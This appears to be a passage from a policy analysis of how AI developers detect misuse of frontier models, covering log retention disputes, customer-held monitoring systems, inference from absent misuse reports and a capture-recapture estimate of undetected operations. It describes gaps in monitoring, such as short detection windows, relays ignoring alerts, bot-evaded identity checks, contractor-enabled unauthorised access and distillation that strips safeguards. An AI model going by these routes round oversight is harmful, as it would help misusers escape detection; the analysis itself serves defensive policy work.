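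Many businesses objected despite those limits. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode existing agreements and allowed no opt-out. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned people in those fields to consider the rule before processing another sensitive document.

Companies may have reasons beyond a preference for secrecy to object to an AI provider storing their conversations. A law firm may hold privileged documents, and a drug company may have safety reports that only certain people are allowed to read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that companies would have to tell their own customers that another firm holds their data, and change their contracts. Attackers could also steal the stored conversations, most of which belong to people who have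 done nothing wrong.

A developer that keeps more data than its rivals may also lose customers to them. In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' headline contrasted this with Anthropic's policy: *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If the customers who leave include attackers, those attackers may move to a service where nobody can review their work.

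Both companies have since looked for a compromise in which automated systems examine stored conversations that their own staff can't read:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses |
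| Who receives an alert | The customer gets the details, and OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
| Who reviews the content | The customer, who may choose to share it | The customer, with no review by Anthropic staff required |

These systems work well for stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to investigate. They are much less useful against a dishonest customer, such as a relay that might ignore an alert about its own users. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company can use its limited signal to decide on enforcement, which gives some protection in such cases.

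Neither system is a good way to discover a capability. A developer might learn from a category and a severity level that someone had tried to develop a cyberattack, but not whether the model succeeded, what scaffold it used, or how much the person contributed. The developer could learn those details only if the customer shared the conversation.

Detection also depends on how far back the automated systems can look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic doesn't say how long its monitoring window is and hasn't argued that detection requires exactly 30 days. The avian influenza work lasted several weeks, so a window of a few days would have covered only a small part of it at any time.

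Anthropic announced its system less than three months after the retention rule began. The default retention period is still 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models released as late as November. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention while they wait for the new system. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, but the change is narrower than its headline suggests.

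### What can be inferred from silence?

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of distillation, apparently the one in which the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities.

At least four explanations fit this result, and several could be true together.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would strengthen it |
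|---|---|---|
| The safeguards work | Zhipu gave up on Fable and moved to models it thought had weaker safeguards | Many blocked attempts, and few successes by independent testers |
| Few people have access | Only approved partners may use Mythos, but Fable is generally available | Misuse of Fable but not of Mythos |
| The models are new | Fable had been available for about nine weeks by the end of August | Cases appearing at the usual rate as use grows |
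| Anthropic missed the misuse | Developers have taken weeks to notice other incidents | Outsiders tracing attacks to these models |

Zhipu's retreat is direct evidence that the safeguards work, but it is only one case, and Zhipu could turn to other models. An attacker who needed an ability that only Fable had might have tried harder.

Restricted access can't be the whole explanation, because Fable isn't restricted. The limits on Mythos have also failed at least once. The Next Web relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group had regularly used Mythos Preview without permission. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appeared to be involved. Fortune (2026) added that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

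Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access, which doesn't establish whether its own monitoring had detected the access. If the group really did nothing harmful, its use doesn't contradict the September finding, but it does show that the absence of malicious use doesn't rule out unauthorised use.

The short time in use could by itself explain much of the absence of published cases. Lutkus records that Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on 12 June, three days after Fable's release, and restored Fable on 1 July. That left about nine weeks of availability in a 39-week reporting period. Suppose Anthropic would normally find six operations worth publishing in 39 weeks. It would then expect about 1.4 in nine weeks and, if cases arise independently, would have a 25% chance of finding none.

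The significance of having no reported cases also depends on the chance of detection. If 20 operations had used Fable and Anthropic had a 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching none would be about one in a million. With a 10% chance of catching each one, it would be 12%. Anthropic could estimate its detection rate by having authorised testers run simulated operations without warning the people who monitor the model. It could also publish the number of blocked attempts, which would help readers judge whether its safeguards were strong or few people had tried to misuse the model.

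These channels would not reveal a capability that nobody has tried to use. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 could solve most of a set of arithmetic problems when asked to think step by step, but no log could have shown this before someone tried asking. A model may have dangerous abilities that even a perfect monitoring system would miss until someone tried to use them in the right way.

### Estimating how much goes unseen

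Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, could give a rough idea of how many misuse operations nobody has found. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

In an invented example, developers find 40 operations in a year and outside investigators find 20, including five that the developers also found. The developers have therefore found five of the outsiders' 20, or 25%. If they found the same share of all operations, the total is

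N = (40 × 20) / 5 = 160.

The two groups have found 55 different operations between them, which would leave 105 unseen. The small overlap makes this estimate imprecise. If chance had produced an overlap of three instead, the estimated total would be 267, and an overlap of eight would give 100.

The method assumes that an operation found by one group is no more or less likely to be found by the other. But developers and investigators exchange tips. Suppose three of the five shared cases reached the outsiders only because a developer told them. Without those tips, the outsiders would have found 17 operations, two of which developers had also found, and the estimate would be 40 × 17 / 2 = 340. Overlap from shared tips therefore makes the number of undetected operations look too small. So does a tendency for both groups to catch the same careless attackers.

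Specialisation has the opposite effect. Developers can see someone preparing malware that never reaches a victim, while victims can see attacks that used open-weight models. Suppose half of the developers' 40 cases never reached a victim and half of the outsiders' 20 involved open-weight models. That leaves 20 developer cases and ten outsider cases that both groups could have seen. With five cases in common, the estimated total of such operations is 40.

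The developers' detection rate among those operations is 50%, and the outsiders' is 25%. If these rates are the same across the groups, the developers' 20 cases without victims suggest another 40 operations, and the outsiders' ten open-weight cases suggest 40 more. The total would then be 120, and the simple estimate of 160 would be too high.

To try this with real data, companies would need a common definition of an operation and a way to match cases without exposing victims. Microsoft and Anthropic seem to have described the same Russian campaign, but others could connect the accounts only because both companies published enough detail. With a third list, such as confidential reports to regulators, statisticians could estimate some of the dependence between the other two.

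Even a good estimate would cover only operations that at least one group had some chance of finding. The toxin projects had no victims and looked like ordinary science, so outsiders might never have discovered them. The estimate would also give only the number of operations, not what the models used in the unseen ones could do.

### Which remedies would close which gaps?

Sharing information between companies would help most when attackers use several models. In the dating case, Anthropic told other AI companies what it had found about their models' part in the operation. If each company had noticed only odd activity, combining their records might have exposed the deception sooner. Sharing can also help with relays, since several companies in Anthropic's distillation cases used the same networks of accounts.

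There is limited evidence that sharing findings between companies works. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform, and the operator returned within days. Sharing may still have helped, because another company could have blocked requests that Anthropic never saw. But no company has published how many operations it stopped because of a rival's warning. Wider sharing would also give more companies access to more customers' private information, so companies would do better to exchange signs of suspicious accounts than whole conversations.

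Customer verification would help most with research whose purpose is unclear. A developer that knows which laboratory a scientist works in, who funds it and what oversight it has can judge an ambiguous request better than a classifier. Anthropic already asks some users to verify their identity after signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. It doesn't report how many people this stops or how many legitimate users it excludes.

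Identity checks can also be evaded. One criminal group in Anthropic's report used bots to get accounts past identity verification at other online services. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, apparently with a contractor's involvement, shows that vetting a partner isn't enough if someone else can use that partner's access.

Even a user's genuine identity doesn't establish what their research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could pass every check and answer every question honestly. A trusted access programme would still narrow the group of people a developer has to watch, but it would also shut out capable researchers who aren't affiliated with a well-known institution.

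The most practical defenses against stolen keys are for customers to keep keys out of public code, which makes theft harder, and to set spending limits, which make large-scale abuse easier to notice. Monitoring across requests, including in systems where the customer keeps the logs, should catch some of the remaining abuse. But both developers' systems are new, and neither company has published detection rates for them.

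Information sharing, verification and log-keeping by commercial providers do little about open-weight models, because users can run them without an account. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, may widen this gap. Anthropic says its research found that the trained model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when those outputs contain little about either subject. The stronger model's safeguards don't transfer with the capabilities. If a developer releases the new model's weights, the best chance of discovering what it can do is for independent evaluators to test it immediately, with good scaffolds and enough attempts, while defenders still have time to prepare.
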